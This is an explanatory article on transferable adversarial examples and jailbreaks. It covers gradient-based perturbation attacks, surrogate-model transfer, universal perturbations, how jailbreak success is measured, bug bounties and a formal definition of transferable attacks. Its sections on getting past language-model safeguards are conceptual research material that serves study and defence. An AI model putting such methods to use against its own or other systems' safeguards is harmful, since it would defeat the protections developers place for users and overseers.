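# Transferable adversarial examples and jailbreaks: what it means for an attack to fool every learner in a class

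## Learners, models and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known kind, a change too small for a person to notice makes an image-recognition model mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. A jailbreak is the same sort of attack on a language model, the technology behind chatbots. It is a text that makes the model produce what its developer tried to prevent. Many of these inputs work only on the model the attacker built them for, but others also work on models the attacker has never seen. For some specially designed tasks, theorists have proved that one attack can fool every learner limited to a given amount of computation.

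### How a learner produces a model

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or the ten digits. A greyscale picture is stored as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image classifier is a function from such lists to categories. The function depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and picks a category depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. A neural network computes many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers.

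Developers collect a training set of correctly labeled examples and choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes in a training set and returns a predictor. The algorithm is the learner and the predictor is the model. One learner can return many models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture on the same pictures, changing only the seed of the random number generator. All ten reached about 95% accuracy, but they were different functions with different weights. Fooling one of them shows only that this particular model can be fooled. To defeat the learner, an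 attacker would need an input that fools whichever network the next training run produces.

A model's error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Measured on the training set this figure usually flatters the model, so developers hold back a separate test set and count mistakes there. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, write the definition as

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq h(x)\,],$$

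where $f$ is the model, $h$ gives the true label, and $D$ is the distribution from which ordinary inputs come. They also put a size on the learner: it is a circuit with a limited number of logic gates, which receives samples and outputs $f$. Counting gates makes it possible to say exactly how much computing a learner may use.

The most important part of the formula is the small $D$. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, uses "generalisation" to mean performance on fresh examples from the same distribution as the training examples. An error rate of 1% is an average over that distribution, so we can infer almost nothing from it about inputs that $D$ almost never produces, and an attacker can send exactly those inputs.

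### Small changes that cause errors

Researchers knew by 2004 that senders of spam could get past linear filters with adversarial examples, according to the history that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The first report of the phenomenon in deep neural networks, and the term "adversarial example" itself, came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. (Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar method in the same year.)

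Szegedy and colleagues started from an image $x$ that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network put $x + r$ in a category they chose. They found one every time, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, the network labelled every altered photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged.

Their measurements on handwritten digits show that the ordinary error rate gave little indication of this. One small network made no errors on its training images and misclassified 2% of the test images. When the researchers altered each test image to fool that network, it misclassified all of them. Random noise of about the same strength produced an error rate of only 2.2%. In a related test, the classifier still got about half the digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. The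 errors therefore depend much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

Attacks in this literature usually have a budget, meaning that the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ only if its size, under some agreed measure, is at most $\varepsilon$. A common rule is that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label. The budget is meant to keep the true label fixed, because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the output without causing an error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires the perturbation to be small in its definition of an adversarial example. The wider definition, which extends to language models, drops this requirement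 and includes any input that someone constructs to make a model err.

### Why a linear classifier can fail this way

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, which is nearly the opposite of the early suspicion that they were too non-linear. The core of their argument is arithmetic that is easy to check.

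Take an image of 10,000 pixels and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The classifier adds up weight times pixel over the whole image, and the sign of the total, the score, decides the category. Now raise every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02, and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. (Ignore the few pixels already at pure black or white, which have no room to move.) Each pixel now contributes 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 more to the score than it did. That is tiny, but every contribution pushes the same way, and there are 10,000 of them:

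$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2.$$

An image that scored −1 now scores +1. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, its confidence has gone from 73% in one category to 73% in the other. But no pixel has visibly changed, since a change of 0.02 is about five steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image.

Random noise has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0002 = 0.02$, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved with steps of the same size.

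In general the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the change per pixel, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. If $m$ stays the same, the shift grows in proportion to $n$, but the largest change to any one pixel does not. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This $\varepsilon$ is much larger than 0.02, as one might expect with only 784 pixels, but people could still read the digits easily.

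A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. They moved every pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss. With the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The wrong labels also persisted over a long stretch as the researchers moved further in the same direction. This suggested that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, rather than tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs, as Szegedy and colleagues had guessed. Broad regions would make it less surprising for two models to share some of them.

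It is less certain how far the linear account explains deep networks, because it assumes that a network's output is close to linear near the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing exactly where a network's output bends along the line from an original image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many linear pieces, and it tended to cross more of them in the attack direction than in random directions. The linear account therefore explains why linear classifiers fail and gives an effective attack on deep networks that takes little compute, but it is not the whole reason that deep networks fail. More than a decade into this research, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of their own field, still described resistance to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

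### What the attacker can see

All the attacks above need the gradient, and computing it requires the weights. An attacker who has the weights has full, or white-box, access. Attackers normally have this access to models whose developers publish the weights.

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally keep its weights private. An attacker can still send inputs and see the outputs, which is called query access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, that how useful query access is depends on the interface. Some interfaces return a confidence score for every category. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time and noting how the scores change. For a 10,000-pixel image, the simplest version of this method takes about 10,000 queries per step. Better methods need far fewer,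 and NIST puts recent ones at typically under 1,000 in total. Other interfaces return only the top label. A small change to the image then almost always returns the same label, so the attacker learns nothing until the image is already close to the border between two categories.

Queries also cost money, run into rate limits and may attract attention. Sometimes an attacker can't make any. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detection software but can't test against it beforehand, so the first input the detector receives is the attack itself.

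An attacker without full access to a model can work on a different one instead. The attacker trains or downloads a source model (many papers say "surrogate"), uses full access to it to build the adversarial example, and sends the result to the target model. An attacker with no access to the target needs a source model to optimise an input. With query access, a source model is optional, since some attacks use queries alone, but it saves queries. The attacker can do most of the work on the source model and query the target only for corrections, or can train the source model on the target's answers so that the two behave alike. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict version of this set-up, in which the attacker makes no queries to the target while building the example.

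An adversarial example transfers when it is made against one model and also fools another, the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this by altering images of digits to fool a small network, then testing them on a second network trained on a separate half of the training data. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar strength. When the alterations were enlarged by more than half, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the larger size. The attack therefore transferred, but even the larger alterations failed to fool the second network on most images.

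### Language models and jailbreaks

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then trains it to act as an assistant. A model trained on so much text can produce content its developer does not want it to provide, so developers add two main kinds of safeguards, safety training and filters. In safety training, which is part of the second stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to refuse certain requests. Filters are separate systems, often language models themselves, that stop the exchange if they classify the user's message or the model's reply as harmful. NIST warns that filters can also be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

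A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. The terms "source" and "target" keep their meanings. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, study attackers who prepare a jailbreak on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one.

The test of success does not carry over to language models. An altered image of a panda should still be labelled "panda", and a program can check whether the classifier gave that label. A request to a language model has endless acceptable and unacceptable replies, and, as Rando and colleagues stress, "harmful" has no formal definition to separate them. Researchers also nearly always drop the perturbation budget and let the attacker write anything. The budget was needed for images because a large enough change to an image can change its correct label, whereas a model is never supposed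 to give a harmful reply, whatever the user types. Without a budget, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied may well count as a successful attack, though it reveals nothing of interest.

A person or a program therefore has to judge each reply. Early studies searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted any reply without one as a success, even if it was useless or harmless. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge, but it makes its own errors and an attacker may also be able to fool it. If the defence being tested is a filter that resembles the judge, the two will miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will look almost perfect. Human judges can also be unreliable, because a non-expert often cannot tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

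A language model can reply differently each time it receives the same prompt, so a single reply is weak evidence of whether a jailbreak works. Angell and colleagues drew ten replies to every prompt and had a judge model score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They took the average score as the jailbreak's strength and the highest score as its success, with a success threshold of 0.5 for a target model. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is only 0.09, but the success is 0.9, well over the threshold. A researcher who had sampled only one reply would most likely have recorded a failure. Two studies of the same prompts and the same model can therefore report very different attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) if one counts single replies and the other counts the highest-scoring of ten.

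## Attacks on one model, on several models and on every learner

Even when researchers count successes in the same way, "this attack works on neural networks" can mean three things. It can mean that each network has some input that fools it, that one input fools several particular networks, or that an attacker has a procedure whose inputs fool whatever network a defender trains next. All three claims combine "for every" with "there is", and much of the difference between them is in which comes first.

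### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Write $f$ for a model, $h(x)$ for the true label of the input $x$, $\forall$ for "for every" and $\exists$ for "there is". The weakest claim is

$$\forall f\ \exists x:\quad f(x) \neq h(x).$$

The attacker sees the model and then picks the input. Without a limit on the perturbation this is nearly empty, since any model with an error rate above zero satisfies it. A stronger claim puts the input first:

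$$\exists x\ \forall f \in \{f_1,\dots,f_k\}:\quad f(x) \neq h(x).$$

Now a single input has to fool all $k$ models. An adversarial example that fools both its source model and one target model is the case $k = 2$. The strongest claim is about learners:

$$\exists A\ \forall L \in \mathcal{C}:\quad \text{the inputs that } A \text{ produces fool } L.$$

Here $A$ is an efficient procedure for making inputs, $L$ is a learner and $\mathcal{C}$ is a class of learners. The attacker commits to $A$ first, and $A$ must succeed even if the defender knows exactly how it works and chooses $L$ with that in mind. Głuch and colleagues define a transferable attack in this form, and also require that accurate learning is possible and that the inputs look ordinary. Their definition doesn't involve a source model, though they point out that the attacker can train one privately and send inputs that fool it.

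The strongest claim, that an attack fools every learner in a class, has to be about a procedure for producing inputs, because a defender can prepare for any single input. If the task is fixed, some learner has the right answer to that input written into its program, which takes a few extra logic gates.

A small example shows how much the weakest and strongest claims differ. Suppose a task has 100 possible inputs, all equally common, and training produces one of 100 models, all equally likely. Model 1 errs only on input 1, model 2 errs only on input 2, and so on. Every model has a 1% error rate and an input that fools it, but no input fools more than one model. An attacker who must choose an input before training has a 1% chance of success, whichever input they choose. A random input causes an error just as often, so knowing every model's weakness doesn't help the attacker.

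A learner that uses slightly more compute does even better by training until it has three different models and answering by majority vote. Any input fools at most one of the three, so the vote is always right. If the class includes this learner, no procedure can fool every learner in the class.

### What the class contains

An author can fix the class by a list of systems, by an architecture or by a computing budget.

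In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied a list of 60 detectors, which sort pictures of faces into real and AI-manipulated. They trained the detectors by combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. A claim about a list covers only the systems on it, not the same systems trained again, and anyone with access to them can check it. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination once, so they could not measure how much retraining changes the results. Lists of commercial systems also go out of date whenever a company updates a model, so "works on all leading chatbots" has no definite meaning without names and dates.

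A claim about an architecture goes further, and authors often leave it vague. Taken literally, "every network with this architecture" includes every possible setting of the weights, and some setting will usually classify the attacker's input correctly. The author therefore has to name a training procedure, a source of data and a probability. For instance, the claim could be that the attack fools at least 90% of the networks this procedure produces from that data. Researchers can test this by training a sample of networks, but a small sample is weak evidence. Even if an attack fools ten out of ten networks trained with different random seeds, a quarter of future networks could resist it and the result would still be consistent with that at the usual 95% confidence level.

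A claim about a computing budget covers every learner that fits within a given number of logic gates, including learners nobody has built, such as voting schemes, programs that are not neural networks, and designs meant to resist this particular attack. A single learner within the budget that resists the attack refutes the claim. Nobody can test every circuit of even modest size, so the claim needs a proof, and the proof has to be about a specified task. Głuch and colleagues proved such a claim for a task they built out of encryption, but their proof doesn't show that anything similar holds for photographs.

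### Two meanings of "universal"

People use "universal" both for attacks that work on many inputs and for attacks that work on many models, which makes these claims harder to distinguish.

The term comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. An ordinary adversarial perturbation is made to measure for one image. They looked for a single small perturbation $v$ that changes a network's label on most images:

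$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,f(x+v) \neq f(x)\,] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images and $\delta$ is the share of images on which $v$ may fail. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. When the current $v$ fails on an image, it adds the smallest further change that pushes that image over the border into another category, then trims $v$ back to the size limit. With no pixel changing by more than 10 steps on a 255-step scale, one such perturbation changed the label that a network called CaffeNet gave to 93.3% of images that had played no part in computing it.

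The formula contains only one model, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say explicitly that their notion differs from transfer between models. They then tested transfer as a separate matter, computing a perturbation on each of six networks and trying it on the other five. The perturbation made on the network VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on every other network, and the lowest figure for any pair was 39.2%. They called the perturbations "doubly universal". (They counted changed labels, so an image that a network had wrong at first counts as a success even if the new label is correct.)

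An attack that transfers between models need not work on many inputs, and the reverse is also true. Szegedy and colleagues altered each digit individually, and some of the altered digits still fooled a second network. A prompt pattern can get one chatbot to answer hundreds of different requests it would otherwise refuse, yet fail on every other chatbot.

AI companies use "universal jailbreak" for a prompt that works on many requests. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines it as a vulnerability that consistently gets past the safeguards of one model family, Claude, across many topics. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered only GPT-5. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all ten biological and chemical test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different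 prompts. The two tasks differ in the order of the quantifiers, just as one attack that fools every model differs from a separate attack for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that worked on five questions on a single model. OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and said that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after July 27, 2026.

Tests confirm that a jailbreak can be universal in the companies' sense without working on other companies' models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal on a model if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried 500 jailbreaks that experts had assembled from known techniques. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5, 231 on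 Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hard cases

Some inputs fool every model without being attacks. Suppose every model, and most people, would call a blurred photograph of a wolf a dog. This is an error because the photographer knows the animal was a wolf. If even the photographer didn't know, there would be no true label for the models to miss. The error is an ordinary shared mistake if the photograph happened to turn up in a test set, but if someone blurred it to cause errors, the photograph is an adversarial example that transfers. A supply of such photographs is still not a transferable attack in the formal sense, because a defender could notice that an unusual number of the incoming pictures are blurred and flag them. The attacker would need hard photographs that the defender could not distinguish from the usual mixture using any test within the budget.

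A mislabelled test item can look like an attack that transfers perfectly. If the answer key labels a picture of a cat "dog", every good model will correctly classify it as a cat and be marked wrong. This is not an attack, because the formal definition measures errors against the truth $h$, which the answer key only approximates. If 2% of the items in a test set have wrong labels, an attack that does nothing will appear to succeed about 2% of the time on every accurate model.

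Jailbreak tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier benchmark. These included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The benchmark had reported "success" rates between 31% and 52% for these prompts without any jailbreak. If any model may properly answer a prompt, an attack tested on that prompt will seem to transfer to every model.

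An image of pure noise has no true label, but a classifier that cannot reject inputs will still assign it a category, perhaps with high confidence. If the right response is to reject the image, then noise fools every such classifier. It is still not a transferable attack on a task with ordinary photographs, because a very simple program can tell noise from photographs, and a formal adversarial defence is allowed to flag suspicious inputs. The conclusion would be different for a task whose ordinary inputs already look random, as encrypted data do.

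The last case is a jailbreak prompt that transfers across twelve chatbots, all of which different developers fine-tuned (trained further) from one base model. The class here is the descendants of that base model. The evidence doesn't support a claim about every model with the same architecture, because one trained from scratch may resist the prompt. It gives even less support to a claim about every learner within a computing budget. It is also much weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be. Mamede and colleagues found that, with the other measured properties held fixed, their two attacks succeeded 21 and 9 percentage points more often when the source and target detectors shared their type of pretraining.

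### Success rates and their denominators

Researchers report transfer as a percentage but use different denominators. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides by all the adversarial images. Mamede and colleagues divide by the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so images it already misclassified don't count. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) divides by only the images that had already fooled the source model. Angell and colleagues define a transferable jailbreak similarly, as one whose success on the source implies success on the target.

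*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam et al., 2026) counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds on both the source model and the target model, and averages over all prompts. This rate cannot exceed the success rate on the source model. If jailbreaks succeed on the source model for 40% of the prompts, the rate is at most 40%, even if every prompt succeeds on the target model.

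The choice of denominator matters because attacks differ greatly in how often they fool their own source. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the target more often (54.6% of images) than the source (49.2%). An iterative version, which takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, fooled the source on 99.6% of images and the target on only 36.5%. The denominator hardly matters for the iterative attack, since nearly every image fooled the source. For the one-step attack, these totals mean that anywhere from 8% to 100% of the images that fooled the source could also have fooled the target.

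In an invented example with four models, an attacker uses model A as the source and makes 100 adversarial images with attack P and 100 with attack Q. The table shows how many images from each attack fool each model.

| | Model A (source) | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 100 | 65 | 52 | 3 |
| Attack Q | 50 | 35 | 30 | 25 |

Suppose that every image from Q that fools B, C or D also fools A. Over all attempts, P fools the three targets 40% of the time on average and Q 30%, so P is the better attack. Counting only images that fooled the source, P's rate is still 40% but Q's is 60% (90 out of 150), so Q is better.

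The two measures suit different attackers. Someone who has to get a particular picture past an unknown classifier should care about the success rate over all attempts. Someone who can use any picture will test pictures on model A first, which takes almost no effort, and discard the failures, so they should care about the rate among the rest. Neither average shows how many images fool all four models at once, which is at most three for P and could be as many as 25 for Q.

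Published averages can hide a similar reversal. Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over thirteen systems, including the source. VA-I-FGSM, a variant of the iterative attack, beats the one-step attack by 32.3% to 30.3% on that average, but loses by 26.7% to 28.7% when the source is excluded.

### Which wrong answer, and how many tries

Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that chosen labels rarely carried over to a different model. The highest success rate was 10%, even when the chosen label only had to be among the model's top five guesses. Newer attacks do far better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack based on transforming the input image produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16,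 and on 41.5% to 93.6% across the seven ordinary target models. Against four of the five defended systems, it succeeded on less than 3%. When a task has only two labels, such as real and manipulated, the only wrong label is the chosen one, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

With language models, one method may also get more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had given the winner 392 replies to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and picked the most promising. They had given the rival one reply. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

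$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak, fifty times each, to a version of Llama 2 at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also counting any success in about fifty tries, though with a different judge. A claim that a jailbreak transfers therefore needs a comparison with the unmodified request, sent to the same target just as many times.

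Sampling more replies per prompt doesn't always raise the measured transfer rate. Cai and colleagues went from one reply per prompt to 35 and saw little change. This is roughly what one would expect, since their formula uses the average over the replies rather than the best one.

Errors by the judge can also make a jailbreak appear to transfer better to one model than to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreak succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge mostly errs by calling harmless replies harmful on the first model and by missing harmful ones on the second.

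The choice of source can matter more than any of this. Mamede and colleagues compared two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT (which makes perturbations that survive small shifts, rotations and noise). Averaged over all source detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%. These averages describe an attacker who picks one source at random and gets one try. The researchers then counted an image as a success if the version made on any of the 59 other detectors fooled the target. AutoAttack rose to 91.9% and CW-EOT to 90.0%, which reversed their ranking. At least one source therefore works for about 90% of images, but an attacker can exploit this only by trying many versions on the target to find one that succeeds.

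## The formal definition of a transferable attack

Proving that an attack fools every learner within a budget requires defining the attack, the learner and the budget. Głuch and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) arrived at their definition while studying the trade-off between defences against adversarial examples and a kind of watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets a developer prove ownership of a model. They found a third possibility, which they named a transferable attack.

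### A task is a lottery over problems

In this model, an input is a string of $n$ bits and a label is 0 or 1. A problem is a pair $(D, h)$, where the distribution $D$ produces ordinary inputs and the function $h$ gives the true label of every string, including strings that $D$ never produces. A learning task is a probability distribution over such pairs, and one pair is drawn from it at the start. The attacker and the defender know the distribution over pairs but not which pair was drawn. They can learn more about it only by drawing labelled examples $(x, h(x))$, with $x$ drawn from $D$.

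For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999,999, written in binary and all equally likely. We draw a secret threshold $t$ at random from the same range and label a number 1 if it is at least $t$. Each threshold gives one pair $(D, h)$, and the task is the distribution over these million pairs.

The lottery represents what the learner doesn't know in advance. It is needed because the model treats a learner as a circuit, and the designer may build a different circuit for each input length. If $t$ were always 400,000, a few dozen gates could compare any number with 400,000 and never make a mistake, without having learned anything. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) point out in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a circuit can store the answers to a single fixed problem.

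A task is learnable to error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ by circuits of size $S$ if some circuit of at most $S$ gates turns labelled examples into a model $f$ such that, for every large enough $n$,

$$\Pr\,[\,\mathrm{err}(f) \le \varepsilon\,] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability includes the draw of the pair. In the threshold task, a learner with 1,000 examples knows that $t$ lies above the largest number labelled 0 and no higher than the smallest number labelled 1. This gap covers about 0.2% of the range on average, and a model that puts its threshold anywhere in the gap can err only inside it.

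This is close to the textbook notion of efficient learning, which allows any running time that grows polynomially with $n$. Głuch and colleagues use an explicit size $S(n)$ instead, because their main theorem compares circuits of size $S$ with circuits of size roughly $\sqrt{S}$, and the term "polynomial" doesn't distinguish between them.

### The game between Alice and Bob

The attacker, Alice, is a circuit with at most $S_A$ gates, and the defender, Bob, is a circuit with at most $S_B$ gates. Both can use random bits and draw labelled examples. Every example a circuit reads takes up input gates, so the gate limit restricts data as well as computation.

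After chance has drawn the pair, Alice draws her examples and computes a batch of $q$ inputs, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_q)$. She sends the batch to Bob, who draws examples of his own and answers with $q$ labels, $\mathbf{y} = (y_1, \dots, y_q)$. His error is the share of the batch that he gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{1}{q}\,\bigl|\{\,i : y_i \neq h(x_i)\,\}\bigr|.$$

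The true labels of the batch serve only to score the game. Bob never sees them, so he can't use them to check his answers.

### The three conditions

Fix an error level $\varepsilon$ below ½ and two probabilities, $c$ and $s$. Alice's circuit is a transferable attack against every Bob of size $S_B$ if the following conditions hold:

- Learnability: circuits within the budget can learn the task to error $\varepsilon$.
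- Transferability: for every Bob of size at most $S_B$,

$$\Pr\,[\,\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) > 2\varepsilon\,] \ge c.$$

- Undetectability: for every circuit $T$ of size at most $S_B$ that reads a batch and returns one bit, with 0 meaning "ordinary",

$$\bigl|\Pr[\,T(\text{ordinary batch}) = 0\,] - \Pr[\,T(\text{Alice's batch}) = 0\,]\bigr| \le \frac{s}{2}.$$

The probabilities again include the draw of the pair, along with everyone's examples and coin tosses.

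This definition follows Definition 10, the formal version in the paper's appendix, which contains the last two conditions. Learnability is part of the informal version in the main text, and the theorems assume it separately. The informal version also gives Bob's size in the transferability condition as $S_A$, while the appendix gives it as $S_B$. With $S_A$, the condition would guarantee only that Alice beats opponents whose circuits are no larger than hers, but in the paper's example, a task built from encryption, Alice's circuit is smaller than Bob's.

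If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the batch size that Głuch and colleagues use for the encrypted task, $16/\varepsilon$, is 1,600 inputs. A model with a 1% error rate makes 16 mistakes on average on an ordinary batch of this size, and Alice succeeds if Bob makes more than 32. The factor of two allows for chance, since the standard bound $e^{-\varepsilon q/3}$ puts the probability that such a model makes more than 32 mistakes on ordinary data under 0.5%. But with only 50 inputs, two mistakes would exceed the threshold, and the same model would make at least two on ordinary data about 9% of the time.

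Undetectability requires a test to flag the two kinds of batch at rates that differ by no more than a set margin. Suppose $s$ is 0.02, so the margin is one percentage point. A test that flags 5% of ordinary batches may then flag between 4% and 6% of Alice's. A test that flags everything catches every attack, but it doesn't tell the batches apart because its two rates are equal.

The strength of a transferable attack depends heavily on $c$ and $s$. For the encrypted task, $c$ is 9/10 and $s$ is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. But in the paper's general theorem, that every learnable task has a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack, the attack has $c = 1/8$ and $s = 19/24$. Such an attack may fail to fool Bob seven times in eight, and a test may flag Alice's batches almost 40 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. These values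 also violate the definition's requirement that $s$ be smaller than $c$. The theorem guarantees one of the three schemes only for a third of all input lengths $n$, whereas the attack on the encrypted task works at every length. The theorem therefore might not apply to photographs of a fixed size, which all have the same $n$.

### What gets in when a condition is missing

The definition must require the task to be learnable, because otherwise an attack could count as successful when Bob would have failed anyway. Suppose each string's label is set by a separate coin toss, and there are far too many strings for anyone to see the same one twice. If Alice sends a batch of ordinary inputs, every Bob gets about half of them wrong, and no test can tell the batch from ordinary data because there is no difference. The task must also be learnable within Bob's budget. If learning it takes more gates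 than he has, Alice can defeat him in the same way.

Without the transferability condition, harmless inputs would count as attacks. In the threshold task, Alice can again forward an ordinary batch, which makes the gap in the undetectability condition exactly zero. But a Bob who has drawn 1,000 examples gets at most about 0.2% of that batch wrong on average.

Without the undetectability requirement, an attack doesn't need to be subtle. Suppose every input in the threshold task carries one extra bit, which is always 0 in ordinary data. Suppose also that $h$, which has to label every string, uses a coin toss to label those whose extra bit is 1. If Alice sends only such strings, every Bob gets about half of them wrong, but a test that reads the extra bit would catch her every time. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss observe that transferability alone is typically this easy, because an attacker can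 send inputs from outside the ordinary range that no small circuit answers correctly.

A cleverer Alice could stay within the ordinary range. She draws 1,000 examples, finds the gap that must contain $t$, and fills her batch with numbers from that gap. Each could turn up in ordinary data, and a Bob with about as much data is most likely to get these numbers wrong. But her 1,600 numbers all fall within a stretch of about 2,000, whereas ordinary ones would be spread over the whole million, so Bob can tell that the batch isn't ordinary by comparing its largest number with its smallest. In the encrypted task, encryption hides this kind of bunching.

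Transferability and undetectability are hard to achieve together. Someone with the true labels could train a model, measure its error on a batch and report an attack if the error exceeded $2\varepsilon$. This test would rarely flag ordinary batches and, if $c$ is high, would usually flag Alice's. The two kinds of batch therefore have to differ, and a transferable attack is possible only if no Bob within the budget can detect the difference without the labels.

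### What the definition leaves out

The definition has no perturbation budget, so Alice may send any strings, whether or not they resemble her examples. Most of the image attacks described earlier start from a clean photograph and may change each pixel only slightly, a limit meant to keep the true label from changing. That limit is unnecessary here because $h$ gives the true label of any string she sends.

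Undetectability limits the attacker instead. Changes too small for a person to see might still leave a pattern that a program could find, and the altered photographs would then break the condition, but entirely new photographs could satisfy it. The condition applies to the batch as a whole, so 1,600 copies of one normal photograph would fail.

The definition has no source model either, which is why Głuch and colleagues call their usage "slightly nonstandard." The usual transfer experiment, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), tries an attack made on one system against another, so success is specific to those two systems. Alice has only her examples and her gates, and she can't query Bob. She may train a model of her own and attack that, but the definition doesn't depend on whether her batch fools it.

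Bob may do all his computing after the batch arrives. He can train a new model for these inputs, clean them up, compare them with one another, or combine the votes of several models. Learning that uses the test inputs as well as the training examples is called transductive learning, and researchers have proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples. The definition covers all such methods, as long as training and answering together use at most $S_B$ gates. It also covers ordinary models that stay fixed after training, since Bob can train one and apply it to the batch.

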